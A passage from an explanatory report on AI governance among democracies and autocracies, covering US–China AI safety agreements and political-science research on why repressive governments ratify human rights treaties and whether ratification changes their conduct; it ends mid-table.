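### A say in writing the rules

A government that had no part in making a rule can dismiss it as foreign. Ryan argues that a system designed by advanced economies and then presented to everyone else is unlikely to get the cooperation it needs. He mainly means developing countries, which often have weak cyber defences and overstretched hospitals and would suffer badly from an AI-assisted attack.

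Sumaya Nur Adan made a similar argument in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit. The Global South loosely means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and includes both democracies and autocracies. Adan thinks that governments that take part early are more likely to stay committed, and that those left out may join a rival grouping instead. She saw an early sign of this in the AI study group that China had announced within BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies, and China has since announced an organisation of its own.

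Her historical evidence is less convincing. Adan blames exclusion for the failure of two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. But opposition inside the rich countries was a major cause of both failures. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after street protests across Europe. Adan also mentions two counterexamples. Other countries copied the EU's data protection law without helping to write it, and a plan for a global minimum tax spread from a small group to more than 130 countries.

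Foreign companies follow EU data rules because they want European customers. A coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips could put similar pressure on states that had no say in its safety rules. The coalition's authority over those states would then matter less, but a government that complies only to get chips will look for other suppliers. China is already trying to make its own advanced chips.

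An agreement's authority may matter more for duties to protect rights, because these are seldom backed by access to a market or a supply of chips. An autocratic government can call a text written by democracies an attempt to impose Western values, but it is harder to say that of a text it helped to draft. However, such a government often objects to the content of the right rather than to who wrote it, so including it in the drafting may weaken the text. A state can also help to draft an agreement without joining it, as Mexico did with the Council of Europe's convention, which it has not signed.

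### A promise that others can quote

Once a government has signed, its own citizens and other governments can try to hold it to its promise. If the convention came to bind Georgia, a Georgian lawyer could cite it in court against a facial recognition system, because Georgia's constitution places treaties above ordinary laws. Even a text with no legal force can be useful. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, and the following year dissidents in Moscow set up a group to publicise Soviet breaches of its human rights promises. The authorities soon imprisoned several of them.

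A treaty promise helps most in countries where courts have some independence and campaigners can work without going to prison. Some electoral autocracies meet these conditions, but hardly any closed ones do. Studies of ratified human rights treaties, covered in a later section, suggest that citizens in some kinds of state do use these treaties.

Citizens can do much less to enforce safety duties. A person refused a benefit by an algorithm knows about it and has a reason to complain. If a company skipped a test for dangerous biological capabilities, few people outside the laboratory would know, and any harm might not occur until years later. Employees could reveal the omission, but in an autocracy they would risk a great deal.

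Other governments are more likely to make use of a safety promise. If China broke one, the United States could cite the breach when asking its allies to restrict trade. The breach would probably change American policy little, because Washington already restricts China's access to chips without that justification. But it might persuade a more hesitant government, such as one in South-East Asia with close ties to both countries.

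### Would a deal with China be enough?

China is the only autocracy with developers close to the frontier, so someone could accept the argument about cross-border danger and still prefer an agreement between just the United States and China to a wider one.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a safety channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, although China's one-page statement gave few details. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. At their November meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*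 (2026), the leaders also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden covered only human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the commitment has outlasted a change of US president and become broader.

The deals are still thin. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. None of the announced terms limits the models that either country may build or lets anyone inspect a laboratory. In the week of the November meeting, the American government tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military promise, but nobody can check whether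 either side keeps it.

Adan accepts that small groups agree faster and that only a few countries produce the most advanced AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that its proposed halt could work without universal membership if the members controlled the chips. American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and South Korean and American companies dominate production of the specialised memory they use. A coalition of those countries and China would leave outsiders with almost no way to produce the best chips.

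That plan needs more than two members, but China is the only autocracy among the suppliers. It would also be awkward to negotiate, because Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not sign a treaty with it as an equal. Another arrangement would have to cover the Taiwanese factories, perhaps export rules that Taiwan adopted separately.

The weakness of a small deal is likely to show later. Adan expects AI development to become cheaper and easier, giving many more countries capabilities that only a few have now. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that better algorithms could one day let outsiders manage without large numbers of chips, though it thinks this would take a poorly equipped country many years. A bilateral deal also has no neutral party. If Washington accused Beijing of cheating, the only other account would be Beijing's, whereas an international inspectorate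 could report to all the members. A bilateral deal would also end if either leader withdrew.

It seems sensible for safety duties to apply first to the United States, China and the main chip suppliers, provided the agreement lets other states join and gives them a reason to. The global minimum tax grew in roughly this way. Waiting for every autocracy to sign would delay limits on the few countries that can now build the most dangerous systems, but a closed deal between two governments would become less useful as the technology spread.

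A bilateral deal between the United States and China would do almost nothing for rights. The announced outcomes of the 2026 summits concern testing, incidents and military decisions, and neither Trump nor Xi has an obvious reason to add a duty to let citizens challenge an algorithm. Anyone who wants China to accept such a duty will have to seek it in a wider forum such as UNESCO, where China has accepted one before, though only in a non-binding text.

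## Why repressive governments ratify treaties they do not keep

AI agreements are too new to reveal much about why autocracies sign them, but human rights treaties have a longer record. *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* (Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, 2008) examines the states that Amnesty International and the US State Department identified as the worst abusers in 2002. Of these, 68% had ratified the UN Convention Against Torture, 86% had ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and all had ratified the convention against racial discrimination.

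Much of the research on motives concerns the torture convention, which took effect in 1987. Its members must make torture a crime, act to prevent it, report to a committee of ten experts, and either prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory. The committee can hear complaints from individuals or other governments only if the accused state has separately agreed to this.

### Opposition parties and cheap concessions

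Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, tried to explain an odd pattern in who joined. Among democracies, those that did not torture joined at the highest rates, as one would expect. Among autocracies it was the other way round. On one index of torture, no autocracy that refrained from torture ratified the convention between 1985 and 1996. Each year, 3.4% of those with occasional torture ratified it, and 5.8% of those with frequent torture. (Vreeland counts a state as a dictatorship if its executive or legislature takes office without a contested election, which is close to V-Dem's idea of an autocracy.)

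Vreeland's explanation is that legal opposition parties lead autocracies both to torture more and to sign the treaty against torture. In a one-party or no-party autocracy, people are sure that dissent will be punished, so few of them dissent and the police torture fewer people. Once a ruler legalises other parties, some criticism becomes lawful, but nobody knows exactly where the limits are. More people cross them, and the police respond with more torture. In Cameroon, torture averaged 2.2 on a five-point scale before Paul Biya legalised other parties in 1992 and 4.4 afterwards. Across all the autocracies he studied, Vreeland estimated that a country with little torture in one year had a 7% chance of practising a lot of it the next year without opposition parties and a 14% chance with them.

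Dictatorships that allow opposition parties tend to use more torture. Those parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and joining the UN Convention against Torture is a minor one. A one-party ruler faces no such demand and may not want to weaken the fear that keeps people obedient. So torture and signing tend to occur in the same countries without either causing the other.

Vreeland tested this on 119 autocracies. Those with legal opposition parties accounted for 43% of the years he observed, but 29 of the 46 signatures (63%) and 26 of the 38 ratifications (68%). After he controlled for wealth, population, trade, religion and what neighbouring countries had done, multiparty autocracies signed at nearly three times the rate of the others, and the level of torture no longer predicted signing.

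Autocracies also favored the less demanding parts of the treaty. Of the 122 autocracies Vreeland observed between 1984 and 1996, only five accepted both optional clauses that let the committee hear complaints.

One objection is that one-party states may simply hide torture better. Vreeland repeated his analysis using only countries that already had opposition parties or legalised them within five to ten years, since former prisoners there could eventually speak. The result held but was weaker in some versions.

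A common cause is harder to rule out. Several of Vreeland's examples, such as Benin and Nepal, legalised parties around 1990 and joined the Convention against Torture soon afterwards, when Western governments were encouraging both. He accepts that Western pressure might explain some of the pattern. He also offers little direct evidence that opposition parties asked for the treaty. His best case is Chile, where Augusto Pinochet legalised parties in 1987, signed the convention that year and ratified it the next, partly because of domestic pressure.

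### Signing as a threat

In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) ask why an opposition would want a treaty that does not restrain the government. They also doubt that Vreeland's statistics can separate the effect of political parties from the effect of torture, because the two so often occur together. They propose instead that some rulers sign because they intend to break the treaty and want their opponents to know it.

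The theory depends on when a ruler is likely to be punished. Domestic courts are unlikely to try a sitting autocrat for torture, and few foreign governments would arrest one. A fallen autocrat is in more danger, because other members of the convention must prosecute or extradite suspected torturers who enter their territory. Signing therefore carries little risk for a ruler who expects to stay in power and much more for one who expects to fall.

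Suppose that a ruler who signs a treaty and later loses office will be punished, a loss of 10 units. A secure ruler has a 10% chance of losing office and an insecure one has a 50% chance. Signing also frightens the opposition into doing less, a gain of 3 units for either ruler. The secure ruler's expected loss from punishment is 10% of 10, or 1, so signing brings a net gain of 2. The insecure ruler's expected loss is 5, so signing brings a net loss of 2. Only the secure ruler signs. The opposition can work this out, so it concludes that a government that has signed will be hard to remove.

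The threat is believable only because the insecure ruler cannot afford to copy it, and that depends on the size of the punishment.

| Cost of punishment | Secure ruler's expected cost | Insecure ruler's expected cost | Who signs when deterrence is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | Both |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | Only the secure ruler |
| 40 | 4 | 20 | Neither |

With a punishment of 4, both rulers sign, so the opposition can no longer tell from a signature which kind of ruler it faces. With a punishment of 40, neither signs. In this example, signing distinguishes the two rulers only when the punishment is between 6 and 30.

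In Hollyer and Rosendorff's model, a ruler values office at V, which the opposition cannot observe, and decides whether to sign a treaty. The ruler then chooses an amount of repression, t, while the opposition chooses how much effort, e, to put into removing the ruler. These choices determine the ruler's chance of staying in office, t ÷ (t + e), so equal repression and effort give an even chance. A ruler who has signed and loses office also suffers the punishment, P.

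When the ruler chooses the best level of repression, the chance of losing office is the square root of e ÷ (V + P), where e is the opposition's effort, V is the value the ruler places on office, and P is the punishment the ruler faces after losing it. P lowers the chance because a ruler who faces prison has more reason to hold on to power. A ruler who values office highly also represses more and is less likely to fall, so the expected penalty for signing is lower. Once the ruler signs, the opposition learns that V is high and reduces its effort, and the chance of falling drops further.

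In the model, if the punishment is moderate, only the rulers who most want to keep power sign. This is worrying for anyone who wants to strengthen a treaty, because harsher personal penalties within that moderate range deter the less determined rulers first. The remaining autocratic signatories are then increasingly those who intend to defy the treaty.

### Do rulers who sign stay in power longer?

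Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the theory on 129 autocratic leaders between 1985 and 1996, of whom 74 never signed. Those who did sign had been somewhat more likely to use widespread torture beforehand, although the difference was only borderline significant. At any given time, leaders of signatory countries faced about half the risk of losing office that other leaders faced. When Hollyer and Rosendorff left out leaders who had inherited a predecessor's signature, signatories faced roughly a third of the risk.

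They also expected opposition groups to become less active. In countries fighting civil wars, battle deaths fell after the government signed, but very few countries signed during a war. Of 28 estimates for strikes, riots, guerrilla movements and other unrest, 23 pointed towards less unrest, but only two, both for strikes, were statistically significant.

Idriss Déby of Chad fits this explanation well. He joined the Convention against Torture in 1995 while fighting several rebel groups and torturing opponents. He held a flawed election in 1996, some of the rebels made peace in 1997, and he stayed in power until his death in 2021. However, many autocrats who never signed also ruled for decades.

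Hollyer and Rosendorff accept that their survival results do not show that signing keeps rulers in power. Under their theory, the most determined rulers sign, and those rulers would probably have lasted longer anyway. A leader who lasts twenty years also has more opportunities to sign than one who lasts two. A second test partly avoids this last problem by measuring the risk of losing office in the year after signing. That risk was still lower, but the test covered only about 40 departures, and just one of the four estimates was significant at the 95% level.

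Another weakness is that the theory depends on punishment, yet a state takes on the duty to prosecute or extradite when it ratifies, not when it signs. When Hollyer and Rosendorff used ratification in place of signing, the effect on rulers' survival in office was of similar size but no longer statistically significant. They prefer signing because the ruler controls it, whereas ratification may need someone else's approval.

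The study's timing is also a problem, because its data end in 1996, before rulers had seen the best evidence that they should fear the convention. That evidence is Pinochet's arrest in London in 1998, after which British judges allowed his extradition to Spain for torture committed after 1988. Pinochet had joined the convention himself, apparently without expecting it to be used against him.

Staying out of the treaty does not protect a ruler either. Chad had not joined when Déby overthrew Hissène Habré in 1990, but Senegal, where Habré took refuge, was a member, and a special court there sentenced him to life in prison in 2016. Signing may still raise a ruler's risk of prosecution, as it probably did for Pinochet, but if the country of exile matters more, the added risk is smaller than the theory requires.

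Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory is therefore possible but not well supported. It requires rulers to fear that signing could lead to their prosecution, and their opponents to understand that fear. Vreeland's account requires only that rulers think signing will do them little harm and will please somebody.

### Low cost, imitation and hoped-for rewards

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that signing requires almost nothing of a government. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that human rights have become such a widely accepted standard that nearly every government wants to be seen endorsing them, and weak enforcement lets repressive ones do so without changing anything. The worst abusers attract the most criticism, so they have the most to gain from signing.

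Hollyer and Rosendorff object that if signing had no downside, every autocracy would sign. But some of the 74 leaders who did not sign held office only briefly, and a government that sees no benefit in signing may not bother, even if there is no downside. The theory that signing has little downside better explains why repression does not stop governments from signing than why a particular government signs in a particular year.

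Studies disagree about the effect of domestic opposition. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that repressive governments with fewer constraints at home were more likely to ratify, because they worried less about being held to their promises. Vreeland found more ratification where opposition parties were legal. The difference may arise because Hafner-Burton and colleagues studied seven treaties and Vreeland studied one, but "constraints" also includes things with opposite effects. According to *Divergent Incentives for Dictators*, opposition parties give a ruler a reason to join the torture convention, while effective courts make membership more of a burden later. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, also link joining a treaty with breaking it, treating them as a single choice that depends partly on the strength of the courts.

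The worst abusers may also avoid some commitments that their victims could use. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012), in *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?*, compared four agreements. On one index, autocrats who tortured more were more likely to join the Genocide Convention, the civil and political rights treaty and the torture convention, but no more likely to join the optional protocol that lets individuals complain to a UN committee. On a broader index of repression, only the result for the Genocide Convention was significant.

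Governments may also copy one another. Vreeland found that an autocracy was much more likely to ratify the torture convention if other countries in its region had done so, although this did not help to explain which ones signed it. Governments that copy their neighbours might have sincerely changed their minds, or they might not want to be the only country in the region that has not ratified.

Many scholars have assumed that governments ratify in the hope of aid, trade or prestige, but *Rewards for Ratification* (Nielsen and Simmons 2015) found almost no evidence of such rewards. The study covered the torture convention, the civil and political rights treaty, and the optional complaint procedures attached to each. It looked for more foreign aid, trade agreements and investment treaties after ratification, and for public praise from the European Union, the United States and Amnesty International.

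The apparent lack of rewards for ratifying is not very surprising, because donors can look at what a government does. When the US Congress restricted economic aid to severe human rights abusers in 1975, it asked for reports on each country's conduct rather than relying on treaty records. Nielsen and Simmons cannot see leaders' private hopes, and an average could hide a few cases in which governments did ratify in exchange for rewards. But they argue that governments would eventually notice if the rewards never came.

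Visible reforms may improve a government's reputation more than signing a treaty does. Bush, Donno and Zetterberg (2024), in *International Rewards for Gender Equality Reforms in Autocracies*, asked professionals in development and democracy promotion to judge descriptions of countries with different policies. Reforms to women's rights improved the reputation of autocracies, even though such reforms threaten a ruler's power less than fairer elections would. Because the study concerned policy changes, it does not contradict the finding that signatures alone do little for a government's reputation.

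Richard Nielsen told MIT News that signing "has a lot more to do with domestic politics" and may be a way to calm a young opposition without giving up power. Vreeland's explanation is similar. However, a lack of foreign rewards is not in itself evidence of a domestic motive.

### Which motives fit autocratic signatures on AI texts?

Governments seldom admit that they signed an agreement because it requires nothing of them, so their statements are only a starting point for understanding their motives. At the Bletchley summit, China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated his government's position on equal rights to AI. India's junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, warned that letting innovation get ahead of regulation had led to the harms of social media. At face value, China wanted an equal role in making the rules, and India wanted regulation. Neither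 statement shows whether the government expected to change anything.

The explanations that follow are inferences. The best explanation for the Bletchley signatures seems to be that signing required no sacrifice and gave a government status, by placing it among those that a major summit had treated as important to AI. Pressure from opposition parties cannot explain why China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed, because none of the three has a party free to demand such a concession. A sincere interest in safety is also plausible, but a government that only wanted status could have signed just as easily.

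Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory does not fit the existing AI agreements well. Neither the Council of Europe's AI convention nor the summit declarations make any conduct a crime or require states to extradite former rulers. A secure autocrat and an insecure one could both sign without personal risk, so signing could not intimidate their opponents. The theory might become relevant if a future treaty made officials personally liable for actions such as building a banned system.

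Vreeland's theory is a more plausible explanation for signatures to the AI convention, since all four autocracies that have signed it allow opposition parties. But Azerbaijan, Serbia and Türkiye also allow them and have not signed. It also seems unlikely that many opposition parties care enough about AI rules to demand that their governments sign. To support the theory, someone would have to find party manifestos or parliamentary debates that made this demand.

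Ukraine's strongest motive may be the hope of joining the EU. Its digital ministry presented its 2023 plan for AI rules as preparation for a law modelled on the EU's AI Act. The convention fits that plan, although the ministry's statement was not about the convention. Nielsen and Simmons's results do not rule out this motive, because EU membership is a much larger reward than the aid and trade agreements they studied, and candidates have to adopt EU law to join.

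Georgia's signature is harder to explain. It signed in September 2024, after EU leaders had said that its accession process had in effect stopped. In November its government said it would not seek to open membership talks until the end of 2028. Perhaps signing was an easy way to look European while relations worsened, or perhaps officials were finishing a process begun earlier. Candidate status alone is also a poor predictor of signing, because Serbia and Türkiye are candidates too.

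The torture convention is a reasonable guide to the AI convention, since both consist mainly of human rights obligations. It is a much weaker guide to a binding treaty on AI safety, which an autocracy might sign to restrain the other members. None of these explanations covers that motive, which would give the autocracy a reason to want the treaty to work, at least for everyone else.

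## How governments behave after ratifying human rights treaties

If governments join human rights treaties mainly because they give up little by joining, their conduct afterwards should hardly change. Researchers have tested this by scoring each government's conduct every year, then comparing members with non-members, or the same country before and after ratification. They usually base the scores on the annual human rights reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International.

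In one of the earliest comparisons, published in 1999, Linda Camp Keith studied 178 countries from 1976 to 1993 and found that joining the UN covenant on civil and political rights brought no improvement on any of four measures. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, place her work in a first phase of research, which found that treaties had no effect or a harmful one. Later studies found improvements under certain conditions, and others then questioned the methods.

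### Members and non-members

Oona Hathaway, an American law professor, made the harmful effect of ratification famous. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and looked at genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in parliament. For torture, she scored State Department reports from 1985 to 1998 on her own five-point scale. A country scored 5 if torture was "widespread" or routine, and 1 if the report contained no allegations or only isolated beatings by officers who were then disciplined.

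The table gives some of her averages, in which each country counts once for every year. Lower scores are better.

| Treaty | What the score measures | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | Genocide, 0 to 5 | 0.074 | 0.093 |
| UN torture convention | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| The same, with complaints by other governments accepted | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.06 | 2.85 |
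| UN covenant on civil and political rights | Unfair trials, 1 to 4 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| UN covenant on civil and political rights | Lack of civil liberties, 1 to 7 | 3.77 | 4.66 |
| African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights | Torture, 1 to 5 | 2.99 | 2.65 |

Members of the worldwide treaties did better on average, although the gap for the torture convention was tiny. Members of the African Charter did worse than the African states that had not joined it.

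Many governments also joined treaties that they were breaking. About 50% of countries with no recorded genocide in a given year belonged to the Genocide Convention, compared with 47% of those where mass killing took between 64,000 and 128,000 lives that year. Hathaway's figures include the killing of political opponents, which the convention does not cover. *The Cost of Commitment* (2003), a later article by Hathaway, gives a similar comparison for torture. About 40% of countries at each end of her torture scale had joined the torture convention.

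Averages like these cannot show a treaty's effect. If rich countries tortured less and also joined more treaties, for example, members would look better even with a treaty that had no effect. Hathaway therefore adjusted for wealth, population, war, democracy, foreign aid and the previous year's score, and asked whether members behaved better or worse than those factors would predict.

Hathaway reports ten results for the worldwide treaties. Eight showed no statistically significant difference, meaning that chance could easily have produced a gap of that size. The other two, one for genocide and one for torture, showed members behaving worse than expected. Both findings depended on whether she adjusted for each country's permanent features, which in effect compares a country with its own past. The genocide result was significant only with that adjustment, and the torture result only without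 it.

The regional treaties produced more bad results. Members of the Inter-American torture convention had more torture than expected in all of Hathaway's calculations. Two apparent improvements, in fair trials in the Americas and civil liberties in Africa, disappeared when she changed details of the calculation.

Hathaway's explanation is that ratification both creates law and announces what a government stands for. The announcement can then shield the government from criticism, which, she adds, may allow abuses to increase. Her statistics do not test this explanation, because they include no measure of outside pressure. She also warned that her results did not necessarily mean that treaties make conduct worse, since abusive governments may be more eager to join, or outsiders may know more about members' abuses. Her figures are much stronger evidence that ratification did not visibly improve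 conduct than that it made conduct worse.

### Empty promises and the people who quote them

*Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. It found that states that had joined more of six main UN human rights treaties scored worse on a combined measure of political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, after controlling for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past conduct.

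Guatemala, for example, joined its first UN human rights treaty in 1982 and had joined all six by 1992, yet its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui calculated the chance that an otherwise average state would fall into the middle category of their scale, widespread repression. For an autocracy with average links to international campaigning and other private organisations, the chance was 28% if it had joined none of the six treaties and 42% if it had joined all of them. For a similar democracy, the figures were 18% and 30%. They took this as a sign that empty promises are equally common in both kinds of state. But their formula used the same underlying treaty effect for every country, so it could not have shown treaties helping democracies and harming autocracies.

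Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also found that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations treated people better. An autocracy that had joined all six treaties had a 46% chance of widespread repression if its citizens had no links to these organisations, and a 37% chance if the links were strong. They think governments ratify for appearances, but that widespread ratification makes human rights a standard that nobody can openly reject. Campaigners then use the standard against governments, including those that never ratified.

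That could be true, but a government that lets its citizens join foreign organisations is probably less repressive to begin with, which may also explain the numbers. Adjusting for democracy and past conduct removes some of this difference but perhaps not all of it.

In *Justice Lost!*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007) studied the governments that the treaties were most meant to restrain. Previous studies had mostly looked for change soon after ratification, or for steady progress, but a police force might take a decade to change its habits, and might change them unevenly. Using data on 182 states from 1976 to 2003, they picked out those that were already repressive when they ratified the torture convention or the covenant on civil and political rights. They then looked for improvement one year after ratification, two years after, and so on up to fifteen.

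The effect of joining a human rights treaty could not be distinguished from chance. Among states at the bottom of the five-point scale, about half improved by at least one step, and the proportion was about the same whether or not they had joined a treaty. That 50% is less encouraging than it sounds, because a country at the bottom can only stay there or move up, so some improvement is likely whatever its government does.

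Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that, among all states, the covenant worked better where democracy or private organisations were stronger. Among states that were repressive when they joined, this advantage mostly disappeared. Letting individuals complain to the UN committee that oversees the covenant made no detectable difference either. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui acknowledge, however, that their study could not show whether some governments would have become even worse without a treaty.

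### Which governments choose to join

Countries choose whether to join treaties, which makes every comparison between members and non-members doubtful. This problem is called selection. Suppose a treaty lets victims complain to an international committee, and thirty governments that rarely torture anyone join it while seventy that often do stay out. On the day the treaty takes effect, its members have a far better record than everyone else, although police behavior hasn't changed anywhere. Selection probably explains most of Hathaway's gap of 2.06 to 2.85 for governments that accepted complaints under the torture convention.

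Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. If Vreeland is right that opposition parties lead autocracies both to torture more and to join the torture convention, autocracies that joined would torture more than those that didn't, even if joining had no effect.

Researchers disagree about which kind of selection is more common. Hafner-Burton (2012), in *International Regimes for Human Rights*, reviewed the studies and calculated that 99% of non-democratic states had joined at least one of the main UN human rights treaties. In several studies, repressive states joined ordinary treaties about as readily as others, but tended to avoid those with extra monitoring. New democracies were quickest to join the agreements that restrict governments most, possibly because their leaders want to make it harder for a successor to undo reforms. If so, good conduct after ratification may reflect what those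 leaders already intended, and the treaty would matter only if it still constrained the government after they left office.

Statistical adjustments can account only for differences that researchers can measure, and no database records a government's sincerity. A standard solution is to find something that affects whether a country joins a treaty but has no other connection with its conduct. Hathaway looked for such a factor and could not find one. Powell and Staton treat joining and breaking a treaty as one choice, which at least avoids the assumption that governments join first and only then decide how to behave.

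### What the reports leave out

The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied to Hathaway in 2003, questioning whether her data measured what the treaties require and whether the date of ratification was the right point for a comparison. Her torture score does leave out any punishment that a country's own law allows. The date matters because some governments reform before they ratify. Japan passed an equal employment law in 1985, partly so that it could join the UN convention on discrimination against women, which it ratified shortly afterwards. A researcher who looked only for changes after ratification would miss that law.

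Another weakness is that the reports include only documented abuse. Suppose police in one country beat 1,000 prisoners a year, and journalists and lawyers document 50 cases. The government joins a treaty, lets campaigners into the prisons and disciplines some officers. Beatings fall to 700 a year, but campaigners now document 200. Someone relying only on the reports would conclude that beatings had quadrupled.

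Hathaway considered whether closer reporting after ratification could explain her results and thought it unlikely. She noticed that when State Department reports mentioned a ratification, they tended to be gentler on the government for a short time afterwards. In a small test in their 2005 study, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui chose 15 countries at random, one of which turned out not to have joined the torture convention. They measured the length of the State Department's section on torture three years before each country joined, in the year it joined and three years later, and found no systematic increase.

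But in their own figures, 11 of the 14 countries had a longer section three years after ratification than three years before, and the average length rose from about 256 words to 551. The State Department's reports may have been getting longer everywhere, and countries with more torture naturally get longer sections, but fuller reporting would also produce this pattern, so the test does not rule it out.

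Standards for what counts as torture can change, as well as the information available. OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?* cites an argument by political scientists Kathryn Sikkink and Ann Marie Clark that the raw torture figures don't account for this. Treatment that counted as torture in 2015 might not have appeared in the report for 1975. Suppose that in 1980 a country's police kill 50 prisoners and beat 500, and the report's readers give it a score of 4 out of 5 because of the deaths. By 2010 the police kill 5 and beat 300, but the report writers now describe each beating in detail, so the country gets another 4 even though its police abuse far fewer people.

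Christopher Fariss, an American political scientist, built a new set of scores in 2014 to correct for changes in how strictly annual reports judge governments. He combined the scores from those reports with records of events such as mass killings and executions. He assumed that the event records meant the same thing every year, but allowed the meaning of the report scores to change. If killings fell while the report scores stayed level, his method would treat this as a sign that the report writers had become stricter. The new scores show conduct improving around the world since about the 1970s, whereas the older ones had shown little progress. In 2018, Fariss used the new scores to study treaties and found that ratification was associated with better conduct.

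Fariss's correction depends on the event records. If governments replaced mass killing with quieter methods such as long imprisonment, his model might show a general improvement when only the methods had changed. Even so, his work makes it hard to rely on the older finding that treaty members behave worse, because stricter reporting alone could have produced it.

### Courts and campaigners in states in transition

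Beth Simmons thought the early studies were looking for an effect in too many places at once. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), she argues that the people with most reason to enforce a human rights treaty are those whose rights it protects. A ratified treaty, she writes, could help them by putting a subject on the government's agenda, giving judges a rule to apply, and persuading people that a campaign is worth the effort because the government has already accepted the principle.

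People will campaign for the rights in a treaty only if they have something to gain and some chance of winning. Citizens of a stable democracy have that chance but already enjoy most of the rights. Citizens of a stable autocracy have a great deal to gain, but protest is dangerous and seldom works. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) gives Tiananmen Square as the example. Treaties should therefore matter most in countries between these two, where people still lack some of the rights and the government is not secure enough to ignore its critics.

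Simmons's results fit this prediction. She studied 13 agreements, and according to Chilton and Posner's summary, seven were associated with better conduct, but mostly in countries that had not been consistently democratic or consistently autocratic since the Second World War. She added case studies of torture in Chile and Israel and of women's rights in Japan and Colombia to check whether campaigners and courts had used the treaties. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* describes the effects as "positive, though limited", and its chapter on torture warns that governments often see torture as necessary to keep order and stay in power. Governments have less reason to resist a treaty on girls' schooling.

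Other researchers have found evidence that treaties can improve governments' conduct through domestic courts. Simmons cites work by Geoff Dancy and Sikkink showing that specific treaty commitments are associated with many more human rights cases in a country's own courts, and earlier work by Hunjoon Kim and Sikkink linking such cases to better conduct. Together, these correlations don't prove that treaties caused the improvement, but they are more convincing than a correlation between ratification and conduct alone.

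Sorting countries this way makes it hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of political change, though. A country counts as in transition because its politics changed at some point, and a change towards democracy usually reduces repression by itself. Chile joined the torture convention in 1988, and Augusto Pinochet left the presidency in 1990. Torture fell, as it probably would have without the convention. The treaty's effect is easier to see later, when courts used it against Pinochet, and a study of only the first few years would have missed that.

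### Improvement that began before the treaties

Chilton and Posner think that much of the favourable evidence may come from a trend that treaties did not cause. If conduct improves slowly everywhere, and countries ratify partway through, the years after ratification will look better than the years before. For example, a country's score, on a scale where 5 is best, might rise from 1 in 1970 to 2 in 1980, 3 in 1990, 4 in 2000 and 5 in 2010. If the country ratifies a treaty in 1990, its average score is 1.5 before ratification and 4 from then on, even though it improved at the same pace throughout.

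Fariss's scores show something similar for the torture convention. The improvement began in the 1970s, and most countries did not join until the 1980s and 1990s. Differences in conduct between countries are also very persistent. Those in 1980, before the convention existed, account for 56% of those in 2000.

Chilton and Posner tested the relationship between three treaties and six measures of conduct, using five standard ways to allow for trends. They found no improvement that held up across the methods. They also ran a placebo test, repeating the calculation many times with randomly assigned ratification dates. These invented ratifications cannot change conduct, so any benefit that appears must come from the method. The benefits they had found for real ratifications were no larger than those the invented ones could produce.

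Stephen Chaudoin and two colleagues ran a related check on studies of international institutions. They used those studies' methods to look for effects on outcomes the institutions could not plausibly have influenced, and found improvements there too.

These are strong reasons to doubt that treaties improve conduct on average, but weaker reasons to doubt Simmons. Chilton and Posner used a simplified calculation and did not test whether treaties work only in some kinds of country. Averages over all countries could easily hide an effect that exists in only a few dozen.

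A trend over time can also make a treaty look harmful. In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's older scores, reported repression rose between 1976 and 1999, as did the number of ratifications. When they adjusted for each year separately, the apparent harm from joining more treaties fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant.

*Testing for Negative Spillovers* (Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons, 2021) examined claims that promoting human rights has bad side effects. It repeated two prominent studies with stricter methods and found only weak evidence in both that governments under pressure over one abuse switch to another that outsiders are not watching, for example from torture in prison to disappearances. Researchers had shown that the abuse under pressure fell while another rose, but this does not show that governments swapped one for the other, since the pressure might have affected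 each separately.

### Results by type of government

| Type of government | What researchers found after ratification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
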